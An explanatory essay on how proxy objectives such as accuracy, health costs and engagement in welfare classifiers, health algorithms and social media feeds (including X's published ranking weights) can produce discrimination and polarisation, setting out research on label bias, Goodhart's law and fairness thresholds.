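# Proxy objectives in deployed systems: how maximising accuracy or engagement can lead to discrimination and polarisation

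## What classifiers and feeds are told to maximise

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that engineers build a system to maximise because their actual goal is harder to measure. A welfare office wants to find applications with serious mistakes, and its software learns to predict which applications a caseworker would have sent to an investigator. A health system looking for its sickest patients may predict what each patient's care will cost. A social media company wants to show people posts they will be glad to have seen, and it ranks posts by how likely people are to react to them. The proxy often matches the goal well enough for the system to be useful. But classifiers have wrongly flagged members of some groups more often than others, and feeds have promoted hostile political posts. Researchers disagree about how much of this the proxies caused.

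Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of system, classifiers and feeds. A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as "investigate" and "leave alone". A feed ranks posts for a particular user. Both use a model that learns from past records to predict something about a new case.

### How a classifier learns

In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined a classifier that the city had built to screen welfare applications. The classifier has typical parts, including features and a label. Its 15 features are facts about an applicant's circumstances and behaviour. They exclude gender and ethnic background, though the designers knew that other features might correlate with both. The label is the recorded answer for each past application, which the classifier learns to predict. Here the label was whether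 city staff had judged the application "investigation worthy".

During training, the model gives every past case a score between 0 and 1, and a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels. A common choice is the log loss. If the label is "yes" and the score is *s*, the loss is −ln(*s*), so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to reduce the total loss. The trained model can then score new applications. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the office acts. In Amsterdam the threshold was 0.56, and the system sent any application with a higher score to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

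To test such a model, engineers hold back some of the labelled cases during training and run the model on them afterwards. Accuracy is the share of those cases in which the model's decision matches the label. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, call this "label alignment". In their harmless example, somebody has labelled the Pomeranians in a set of animal photographs as cats, so the model learns to call Pomeranians cats. Their serious example is lending in the United States, where lenders turned down qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model that learns from those records will repeat the error, and if the held-back cases come from the same records, the repeated error will count as a correct answer.

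### Counting the mistakes

Accuracy also counts two kinds of mistake equally, though their consequences are very different. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier screens 1,000 welfare applications, of which 100 need investigating.

| | Needs investigating | Does not need investigating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 750 |
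| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The classifier is right about 70 + 720 = 790 applications, so its accuracy is 79 per cent. Three other rates come from the same four cells:

- The flagging rate is the share of all applicants whom the classifier flags: 250 / 1,000, or 25 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who did nothing to deserve it: 180 / 900, or 20 per cent.
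- The false discovery rate is the share wrongly flagged among everyone flagged: 180 / 250, or 72 per cent.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both have the 180 false positives as their numerator. An honest applicant would want to know the false positive rate, which is the chance of being wrongly flagged, whereas an investigator opening a flagged file would want the false discovery rate, which is the chance that the file is a false alarm.

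A classifier that flagged nobody would be right about 900 of these 1,000 people. It would be useless, yet its accuracy would be 90 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the classifier in the table. This happens because the base rate, the share of people for whom the predicted outcome is true, is only 10 per cent. When an outcome is rare, a reader can learn little from a high accuracy figure without the counts in the four cells.

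When a model's errors are counted separately for each subgroup of the population, different error rates can give opposite answers about which group the same decisions treat worse. Lighthouse Reports found this in the first version of Amsterdam's model. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the model flagged 43.88 per cent of those without Dutch nationality and 25.86 per cent of the Dutch, so its false positive rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, 39.60 per cent of the Dutch were false alarms, against 33.33 per cent of the others, so its false discovery rate was higher for the Dutch. The published rates imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47 per cent of Dutch ones were labelled as warranting investigation. The counts of correct and incorrect predictions don't show whether the 60 per cent reflects how applicants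 behaved or how caseworkers had judged them.

Calibration is a property of the scores before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of positives in every group, so that 30 per cent of the people scored at 30 per cent turn out positive, whichever group they belong to. If a model gives that score to 200 men and 100 women, about 60 of the men and 30 of the women should need investigating. If 45 of the women do, the score understates the risk for women, and an official who reads it at face value will unintentionally treat the two sexes differently. A calibrated score can still flag one group far more often than another, because when base rates differ, a larger share of the group with the higher rate will usually score above the threshold.

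A model can also easily lose calibration when it moves from training to deployment. Amsterdam drew its training data from past investigations, so more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's ordinary screening flagged only around 7 per cent of recipients. Lighthouse Reports found it unsurprising that a model trained on the first population was badly calibrated for the second.

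### How a feed ranks posts

The simplest feed is chronological: it shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, with no prediction. Most large platforms instead use engagement ranking by default. They order posts by how much engagement each is likely to get from the user, measured by recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

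Ten predictions do not make an order, so the platform has to boil them down to one number. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan set out the rule in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A model estimates the probability of each reaction, the system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, and the sum is the post's score:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

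The model learns the probabilities from what users have done before. The company picks the weights.

A hypothetical platform counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 10. For one user, the model predicts that post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while post B has a 0.03 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a reply.

- Post A scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20.
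- Post B scores 1 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.43.

Post B comes first, although the user is more than three times as likely to like post A. If the company gave replies and likes equal weight, A would come first, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.07. B overtakes A only when a reply counts for more than about 2.3 likes, so the company can change the order by changing that weight alone. People reply for many reasons, such as to congratulate, ask a question or quarrel, but a plain reply probability doesn't distinguish between them.

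Milli and colleagues describe such systems as optimising for revealed preferences, meaning that they treat a user's engagement with a post as a sign that the user wanted to see it. The alternative is to use stated preferences, which are what users say they want to see when asked. The two can differ, for example when someone reads an argument between strangers to the end and then regrets it.

### The weights X has published

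The weights in that example are close to real ones. Twitter (now X) released its recommendation code and weights on 31 March 2023. Narayanan pointed out at the time that it was the first major platform to disclose its formula. Social Media Today listed a weight of 0.5 for a like and 1 for a retweet. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives 13.5 for a reply, 27 times the weight of a like. If the tweet's author then engaged with the reply, the weight was 75, and a report to the platform counted for roughly −369, according to the newsletter *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

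X has since replaced the system and released the new code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). A single large model, built on the same design as the chatbot Grok, now makes the predictions, but the score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities, according to the project's description, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*. An update on 15 May 2026 added a pre-trained model and a way to run the ranking from end to end (xAI, *x-algorithm*, 2026). The working weights became available only on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), gives the fullest list, and Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports the same values for the main positive reactions.

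| Predicted reaction | Weight, 2023 release | Weight, August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (formerly retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report to the platform | about −369 | −234 |

In August, a reply had ten times the weight of a like. Following the author had a weight of 4, and copying the post's link to send it elsewhere had 20, the largest of the ordinary positive weights. Muting the author had a weight of −58.8, pressing "not interested" −43.2 and blocking the author −31.2.

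X's weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to have any influence. Many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes. X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct this.

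With the August weights, the invented post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.215. If the model also predicts a one in 2,000 chance that this user will report post B, the penalty is 234 × 0.0005 = 0.117, and B drops to 0.098, just below A. So the formula can demote an offensive post, but only if the model predicts a high enough chance that this viewer will object. A post that abuses the other political side would lose very little when shown to someone who enjoys the abuse.

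The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists several adjustments made after the sum: a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow, a growing discount on repeated posts by the same author, and a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. The weights also change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, his reading of the latest release, the X user Mick reports that by early December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72. He also found labels meant to cancel the reply points of posts that fish for replies, but could not confirm that X had switched on the cancellation.

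No outsider could have known all this a few years ago, but it doesn't show which posts gain. That depends on the probabilities, and therefore on how millions of people respond to what a feed shows them. Narayanan warned in 2023 that doubling a post's score need not double its reach, because users and the ranking keep influencing each other. To find out what a feed amplifies, researchers have to audit it by comparing the posts it selects with those in a chronological feed.

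### Polarisation, and what is in dispute

Political scientists use "polarisation" for at least two things. One is people moving apart in their opinions, for example on tax or immigration. The other is affective polarisation, or dislike of the other political side, which can grow whatever happens to people's opinions. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) and taking the gap. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. The gap can widen because people like the other party less or because they like their own party more, so careful studies report the two ratings separately.

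An audit that finds more insults in an engagement-ranked feed than in a chronological one does not show that the feed has made anyone more polarised. To show that, researchers have to change what people see and survey their attitudes before and after.

The evidence on classifiers shows a similar gap between measurement and harm, because unequal error rates are easy to count but hard to interpret. People disagree about why systems built to maximise accuracy or engagement have treated some groups worse than others and promoted hostile political content, and therefore about how to fix these problems. Some think the objective measures the wrong thing, and that a better label, or a better signal of what users value, would remove much of the harm. Others think the objective mostly reflects existing differences in people's circumstances or in what they like to read, so changing it would not address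 the cause and might reduce accuracy or satisfaction. Still others argue that even a well-chosen objective is not enough by itself, and that designers must add separate requirements, such as a fairness constraint that keeps a particular error rate equal or nearly equal across groups.

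## The view that the objective measures the wrong thing

People who blame the objective often start from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The philosopher Sven Neth gives the usual wording in *Against Proxy Optimization*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". His example is a university department that counts publications because it can't easily measure good research. At first, the number of publications and the quality of the research both rise. Then the department's members, who have limited time, start publishing many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

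In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model to work out when a measure will fail and how badly. Goodhart's law, as a saying, doesn't specify either.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

The model has four parts:

1. The state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility, *U*, rises with every attribute.
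2. Resources are limited. A cost function, *C*, also rises with every attribute, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are affordable. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
3. The designer cannot write down everything that matters, so the proxy counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*.
4. The system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

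Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible route, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

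| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true utility rises and then falls. Early on, the feed has spare resources, and trading a little diversity for a larger gain in revenue is worthwhile. After the middle row, each gain in revenue or engagement quality is worth less than what is lost to get it.

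Diversity and well-being both end at zero because, as long as either is above its floor, the system can lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on revenue and raise the proxy further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its floor, whatever optimisation method the system uses.

That result doesn't prove harm, because the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem adds two conditions. The first is compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the set of states that are feasible and at least that good must be closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If both hold, true utility will eventually fall below any chosen level. Compactness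 tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility or uses more resources than the last.

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. It is too weak, because it predicts harm only when the floors are low. If the feed in the table had started at 1, 1, 6 and 6, its true utility would have been 14, and maximising the proxy would have raised it slightly to 14.1. Compactness is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If utility can never drop below −10, every state the resource constraint allows is at least that good, and those states extend downwards without end because the definition ignores the floors. Yet proxies can still fail when utility has a lower limit.

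He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best possible state have at least one omitted attribute above its floor. If it holds, a system that maximises the proxy will miss the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, requires that some omitted attribute be above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than they are today. The feed in the table meets this condition because the best possible mix with no well-being has a true utility of about 17.3, below the starting 18.

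Actual Balance seems the most useful of these conditions, because people can argue about whether it holds for a particular system without putting a number on utility. They only need to judge whether losing what the objective omits altogether would be worse than the present. But all these results concern the long run and don't predict how soon a proxy will become harmful.

The theory also doesn't predict who loses. It probably comes closest to addressing discrimination when Neth allows an attribute to stand for one person's well-being. By the same reasoning, a proxy that ignored some people would eventually reduce their well-being to its minimum.

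Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose repeatedly changing the proxy. At each stage the designer calculates every attribute's sensitivity, (∂*U*/∂*s*) / (∂*C*/∂*s*), which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The designer then includes the attributes with the highest values in the proxy. True utility is sure to rise for a while, provided the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth objects that a designer who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. He prefers to stop optimising when things get worse, though he admits that people may not notice in time.

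### Health costs in place of health needs

A proxy can also be wrong from the start, when designers replace the goal with a quantity that is only correlated with it. The best-documented case comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had rare outside access to a commercial algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, together with the patients' medical records.

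Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. This one used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically became candidates for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

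The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white ones. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm was nevertheless good at its assigned task, and its scores were roughly calibrated for cost. Among the top 5 per cent of patients, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even a perfect prediction of costs would have reproduced the whole gap. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, and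 to distrust and discrimination within medicine.

They then ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm would have in advance. For a more realistic test, they trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

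| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the model was trained to predict illness instead of cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether it became less accurate depends on its purpose. A hospital that wanted only to save money could defend predicting cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the programme's purpose.

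Human oversight did little to close the gap. Doctors made the final decision, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and selection by predicted illness within the same score bands would have given 26.9 per cent.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. People who see doctors less often will have fewer diagnoses. If Black patients' conditions are more often missed for this reason, even the third model understates their needs.

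After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the maker tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the rest of the model the same, the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable". They began working unpaid with the maker to build the change into a later version. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, from a health policy institute whose foundation funded the study, reported that they were also offering free help to remove bias from health-care algorithms. The test used existing records, so the 84 per cent reduction measures how the scores changed, not how patients fared.

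### Impulses in place of preferences

Clicks are a similar proxy in a feed. They are plentiful, easy to record and related to what people want, but they differ from it systematically. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps, and the host assumes the guest enjoyed them and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. The host's assumption would probably have been right if the bowl had contained salad.

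Their formal model divides each user into an impulsive self, "system 1", and a reflective one, "system 2", whose preferences it treats as the user's real ones. Each post has a probability *p* of appealing to system 1, and when it does, the user automatically goes on to the next post. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. After a certain number of posts, system 2 gains nothing from seeing more and is wasting its time. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that system 1 is impulsive.

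Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user guided by system 2 wants ten posts on average, gains 0.5 from each and loses 1 on every post after that. Impulse adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted posts to the average visit.

- If *p* is 0.5, a visit lasts 11 posts and leaves the user 4 better off.
- If *p* is 0.8, it lasts 14 posts and the gain shrinks to 1.
- If *p* is 0.9, it would last 19 posts and leave the user 4 worse off, so the user stops visiting.

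A company that measured the length of visits would count the change from 11 to 14 as an improvement and continue in the same direction until its users suddenly quit. Yet visits would also get longer if the posts improved and system 2 wanted more of them, which would make users happier. The company can't tell from the length of visits which has happened. Kleinberg and colleagues don't deny that companies chase profit, but they assume throughout that the company cares only about its users' welfare, and show that even such a company could make this mistake.

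Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, name the difficulty and extend it to classifiers. An inversion problem arises when the goal depends on a mental state but the data contain only behaviour, so someone has to infer the mental state from the behaviour. A submarine's crew does something similar with sonar, using the physics of sound in water to work out a distance from the delay of an echo. Doing the same with clicks would require a psychological theory of when people act against their own wishes.

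*The Inversion Problem* gives the medical example of a model that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' reports. Its designers want it to learn the radiologists' expertise, but the reports also reflect their fatigue, and errors may be as much as 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. More reports would only help the model predict more precisely what tired radiologists would write. Balancing several objectives does not help either if the data contain no measure of the real goal. By that reasoning, a feed such as X's can combine many predicted reactions and still miss what its users want.

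Partial solutions exist. Search engine designers knew that people click on the top results partly because of their position. After eye-tracking studies had measured this habit, designers could allow for it when ranking results.

This view is weakest where it assumes that what people want on reflection is what they really want. *The Inversion Problem* concedes that nobody can measure true preferences and uses "true preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. But some people might still want to read insults aimed at the other party after thinking about it calmly, and a feed based on their considered preferences would be no less hostile.

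### Facebook's feed and its friend suggestions

If impulsive behaviour is the problem, a system trained on snap decisions should be more biased than one trained on careful decisions. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this for bias against out-groups, meaning people of a different race or religion from the user. In the laboratory, the out-group was sometimes people of a different gender.

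The researchers began with an experiment in which 981 people each chose four films from a list. Each film came with a recommendation from a randomly assigned stranger whose name suggested a race and gender. To vary time pressure, the researchers gave some participants 15 minutes and a slow clock, and others 5 minutes and a countdown in milliseconds. Participants picked about 17.8 per cent of the films that out-group members recommended. They favoured their own group by 1.4 percentage points when they had plenty of time and by 3.1 when they were rushed. The researchers then trained one ranking model on the unhurried choices and another on the rushed ones. The first placed own-group recommendations about 1 position higher than the others, and the second placed them 2.7 positions higher.

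A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. Their choices showed no significant bias in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller for the rushed group (0.5 points against 0.8). Yet the model trained on rushed choices favoured the men's own group by 3.3 positions, compared with 1.9 for the other model. Agan and colleagues explain that averaging over similar cases lets a model pick up a pattern that noise obscures in individual choices. That is possible, but the explanation is shaky because the rushed choices showed no sign of greater bias than the others.

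The researchers then audited two of Facebook's own algorithms. The News Feed ranks friends' posts, and people scroll through it quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and in a survey of 300 users, people reported using it with more thought and care. For the News Feed audit, 662 American users shared their screens and went through their first 60 posts. They rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person, on a scale from 1 to 7, and interviewers noted the poster's apparent race. The users, who did not know the study was about race, wanted to see own-group and out-group posts about equally. But among posts with the same rating, the News Feed placed own-group posts 1.19 positions higher than out-group posts. An audit of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found a gap of 1.11 positions.

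The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias in either country. The United States estimate rules out an advantage of more than about 0.19 positions for the user's own group, but the Indian sample was too small to rule out a moderate advantage.

A gap of just over one place in 60 is modest, and *The Inversion Problem* overstates it by describing Muslim friends' posts as "much lower" in Hindu users' feeds. The gap can still grow, because people mostly read the top of a feed and react to only some of what they read. In a subsample of 104 American users, own-group posts made up 44.7 per cent of the ten posts people most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten in the feed and 59.9 per cent of the last ten they had reacted to. If the algorithm learns from those reactions, its next ranking will be based on the most biased of the three sets of posts.

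Agan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two algorithms doesn't isolate impulsiveness. The algorithms have different purposes, and the researchers could not see how either works. They also asked users how much they wanted to see a post, but how familiar they were with a suggested friend. The audits measured contact across racial and religious lines, so they provide no direct evidence about political hostility.

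The proposed fix resembles the change of label in the health-care case. A platform would survey a small sample of users about what they want to see, train a model to predict where clicks and stated preferences differ, and use those predictions to correct everyone's ranking. Without a survey, it could compare quick reactions, such as lingering on a post, with slower ones, such as writing a comment.

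### What a better target should change

Obermeyer and colleagues are the clearest advocates of this view for classifiers. For feeds, the case rests largely on work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and by Agan and colleagues. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan co-authored the health-care study, both papers on users' preferences and the Facebook audit, so the arguments about classifiers and feeds are less independent than they may look. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion from theory. They also blame engagement metrics for part of the polarisation online, but they rely on earlier work for that claim and do not test it.

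If the view is right, the harm should shrink when designers change only the target and keep the same data and training method. This held for the health-care algorithm when it was tested on its maker's records. The view would be wrong about a classifier if its error rates stayed just as unequal after designers trained it on a label closer to the real goal, and about a feed if users who had time to reflect still asked for the hostile posts they click on. Researchers have since compared engagement-ranked feeds with what users say they want, and have run trials of other ranking rules.

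## The view that the objective reports differences already there

Even perfect labels would not make a classifier's error rates equal across groups. If a disease is more common in one group, an accurate model will usually flag a larger share of that group's healthy members. Some statisticians therefore think unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. Some social scientists similarly attribute hostile feeds mainly to what people look for and to divisions that began outside the platforms. If these views are right, changing the objective would leave the underlying causes in place and may do harm.

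### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case about classifiers in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which builds on a paper of the same name by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018). They begin with the costs and benefits of a decision. Screening someone for diabetes is worthwhile when

risk of diabetes > cost of the test / benefit of early treatment

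If early treatment is worth 50 times as much as the test costs, patients gain from the test on average only if their risk of disease is above 2 per cent, whatever group they belong to. A single threshold is therefore best for each patient and for the population as a whole.

In an invented example with two groups of 1,000 people, the scores are calibrated, and doctors test everyone whose risk is above 15 per cent.

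| Risk score | Group A | Group B | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 people, 40 ill | 760 people, 76 ill | No |
| 20% | 300 people, 60 ill | 170 people, 34 ill | Yes |
| 50% | 300 people, 150 ill | 70 people, 35 ill | Yes |
| Total | 1,000 people, 250 ill | 1,000 people, 145 ill | |

Group A has 750 healthy people, and doctors test 390 of them, so its false positive rate is 52 per cent. In group B, doctors test 171 of 855 healthy people, a rate of 20 per cent. Yet any two people with the same risk get the same decision.

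The doctors could equalise the rates by testing only the people in group A who score 50 per cent. Group A's false positive rate would fall to 150 out of 750, or 20 per cent, matching group B's. But its missed cases would rise from 40 to 100. The group would have 300 fewer tests, so it would save five tests for each extra case missed. A threshold of 15 per cent implies that finding a case is worth nearly seven tests, so the change would hurt the group it was supposed to help. People in group B with a 20 per cent risk would still be tested.

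Corbett-Davies and colleagues found this pattern in a health survey of about 15,000 American adults, in which 11 per cent of Asian Americans and 9 per cent of white Americans had diabetes. At a recommended risk threshold of 1.5 per cent, doctors would screen 81 per cent of the Asian Americans and 69 per cent of the white Americans, with false positive rates of 79 and 67 per cent. To screen 75 per cent of each group, they would need a threshold of 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and 1 per cent for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans at low risk would have an unnecessary one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that maximises benefit will equalise either screening rates or false positive rates.

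Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether two groups face the same standard depends on what happens to people at the margin, whose risk is right at the threshold. A false positive rate also depends on how many people in each group are far above or below it. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) sets out a better test. Among people who score exactly at the threshold, the outcome should be equally common in every group. If it is rarer among women than among men, women face a stricter standard despite the same nominal threshold. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes a related measure of how far a classifier's decisions differ from those that a single threshold on the true probabilities would produce.

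Leaving a protected characteristic such as race or sex out of a model can create a double standard. At the same age and body mass index, Asian Americans are more likely than white Americans to have diabetes, so a model that ignores race underestimates Asian Americans' risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that such a model's 1.5 per cent threshold would work like a threshold of 3 per cent for Asian patients and 1 per cent for white patients. They accept that the legal and social reasons for leaving race out may sometimes outweigh this drawback.

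### Who pays for the errors

Equal false positive rates can even be a sign of a worse model. Corbett-Davies and Goel analysed records from Broward County in Florida, where police rearrested 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants for violent offences. Their model ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups. Given one defendant who was rearrested and one who was not, it ranked the first as riskier 76 per cent of the time among Black defendants and 75 per cent among white defendants. But its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The researchers then deliberately made the model worse by giving high-risk and low-risk Black defendants the same averaged scores. The false positive rates matched only when the model's success rate at ranking Black defendants had dropped to 57 per cent, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

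The argument that everyone loses from equal rates is less convincing for detention than for medicine. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that society should detain defendants with at least a 25 per cent risk of violent crime. To equalise false positive rates, courts would need thresholds of about 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white ones. (The paper prints these figures in reverse, but its discussion makes sense only in this order.) The rule would then be too strict for white defendants. Black communities would face more crime, because most victims of violence know their attacker. But a Black defendant with a 28 per cent risk would go free, and nearly three-quarters of such people would not have committed a violent crime.

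An honest welfare applicant likewise gains nothing from an investigation, and any savings go to the city. Investigating more honest applicants from one group burdens them, even if the same threshold applies to everyone. The single-threshold argument can explain how this burden arises without prejudice, but it doesn't settle whether the burden is acceptable.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues think decision-makers may aim to help a disadvantaged group but should state that aim directly. In a simulation of a million college applicants competing for 250,000 places, they imposed five formal definitions of fairness in turn. For each definition, some policy that ignored it could admit both more students from the disadvantaged group and a better-prepared class.

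### Where the argument depends on the data

A single threshold is only as fair as the score it is applied to, and a calibrated score can still be unfair. Suppose a bank bases its risk scores only on postcodes, and Black applicants mostly live in areas where many borrowers default. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated. Yet the bank can use them to refuse nearly all its Black applicants, including those with good incomes and credit histories. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who give this example, conclude that a score should use all the relevant information.

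The label must also be right. The health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used the same cut-offs for everyone and still passed over sicker Black patients. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Police may arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence, so a model trained on arrests can overstate Black people's risk. If police then patrol wherever the model predicts crime, they will record more crime there. Corbett-Davies and Goel think arrests for violence are a safer label than arrests for drugs, because the racial mix of those arrested for violence is similar to the mix that victims report.

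If this view is right about a particular classifier, the gap in error rates should persist after designers switch to a label closer to the real goal. Under that label, people at the threshold should also turn out positive equally often in every group. Forcing the error rates to match should then leave more sick people untreated, or put more low-risk people through checks, than a single threshold would.

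### What users bring to their feeds

The best-known version of this argument for feeds came from Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, in his 2021 essay "You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango". He wrote that it would be easier to blame algorithms for everything, "but there are deeper and more complex societal forces at play", according to DT Next's *People need to make peace with machines, says Nick Clegg*. He told readers to examine their own role before concluding that machines had manipulated them. Clegg had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation* described the essay as an attempt to move the debate onto terms more favourable to Facebook.

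A reply in Tech Policy Press called Clegg's view that people make free and informed decisions "the myth of the empowered user". Part of this criticism is hard to answer, because people can react only to posts they see, and the feed has already ranked those posts. A record of what users "chose" is therefore partly a record of earlier rankings.

Researchers can separate existing differences from the effects of ranking by comparing the posts that could have appeared in people's feeds with those the ranking selected. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* re-examines such a comparison for Facebook, which measured how far liberals and conservatives see different material. Ranking appears to increase the separation when researchers count by website, but the separation is the same before and after ranking when they count by individual link. The link count is probably the better guide, because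 a site such as YouTube can look politically mixed as a whole while hosting one video that only conservatives watch and another that only liberals watch. Neither count measures hostility, so a feed could show both sides equally varied news and still favour the angriest posts about it.

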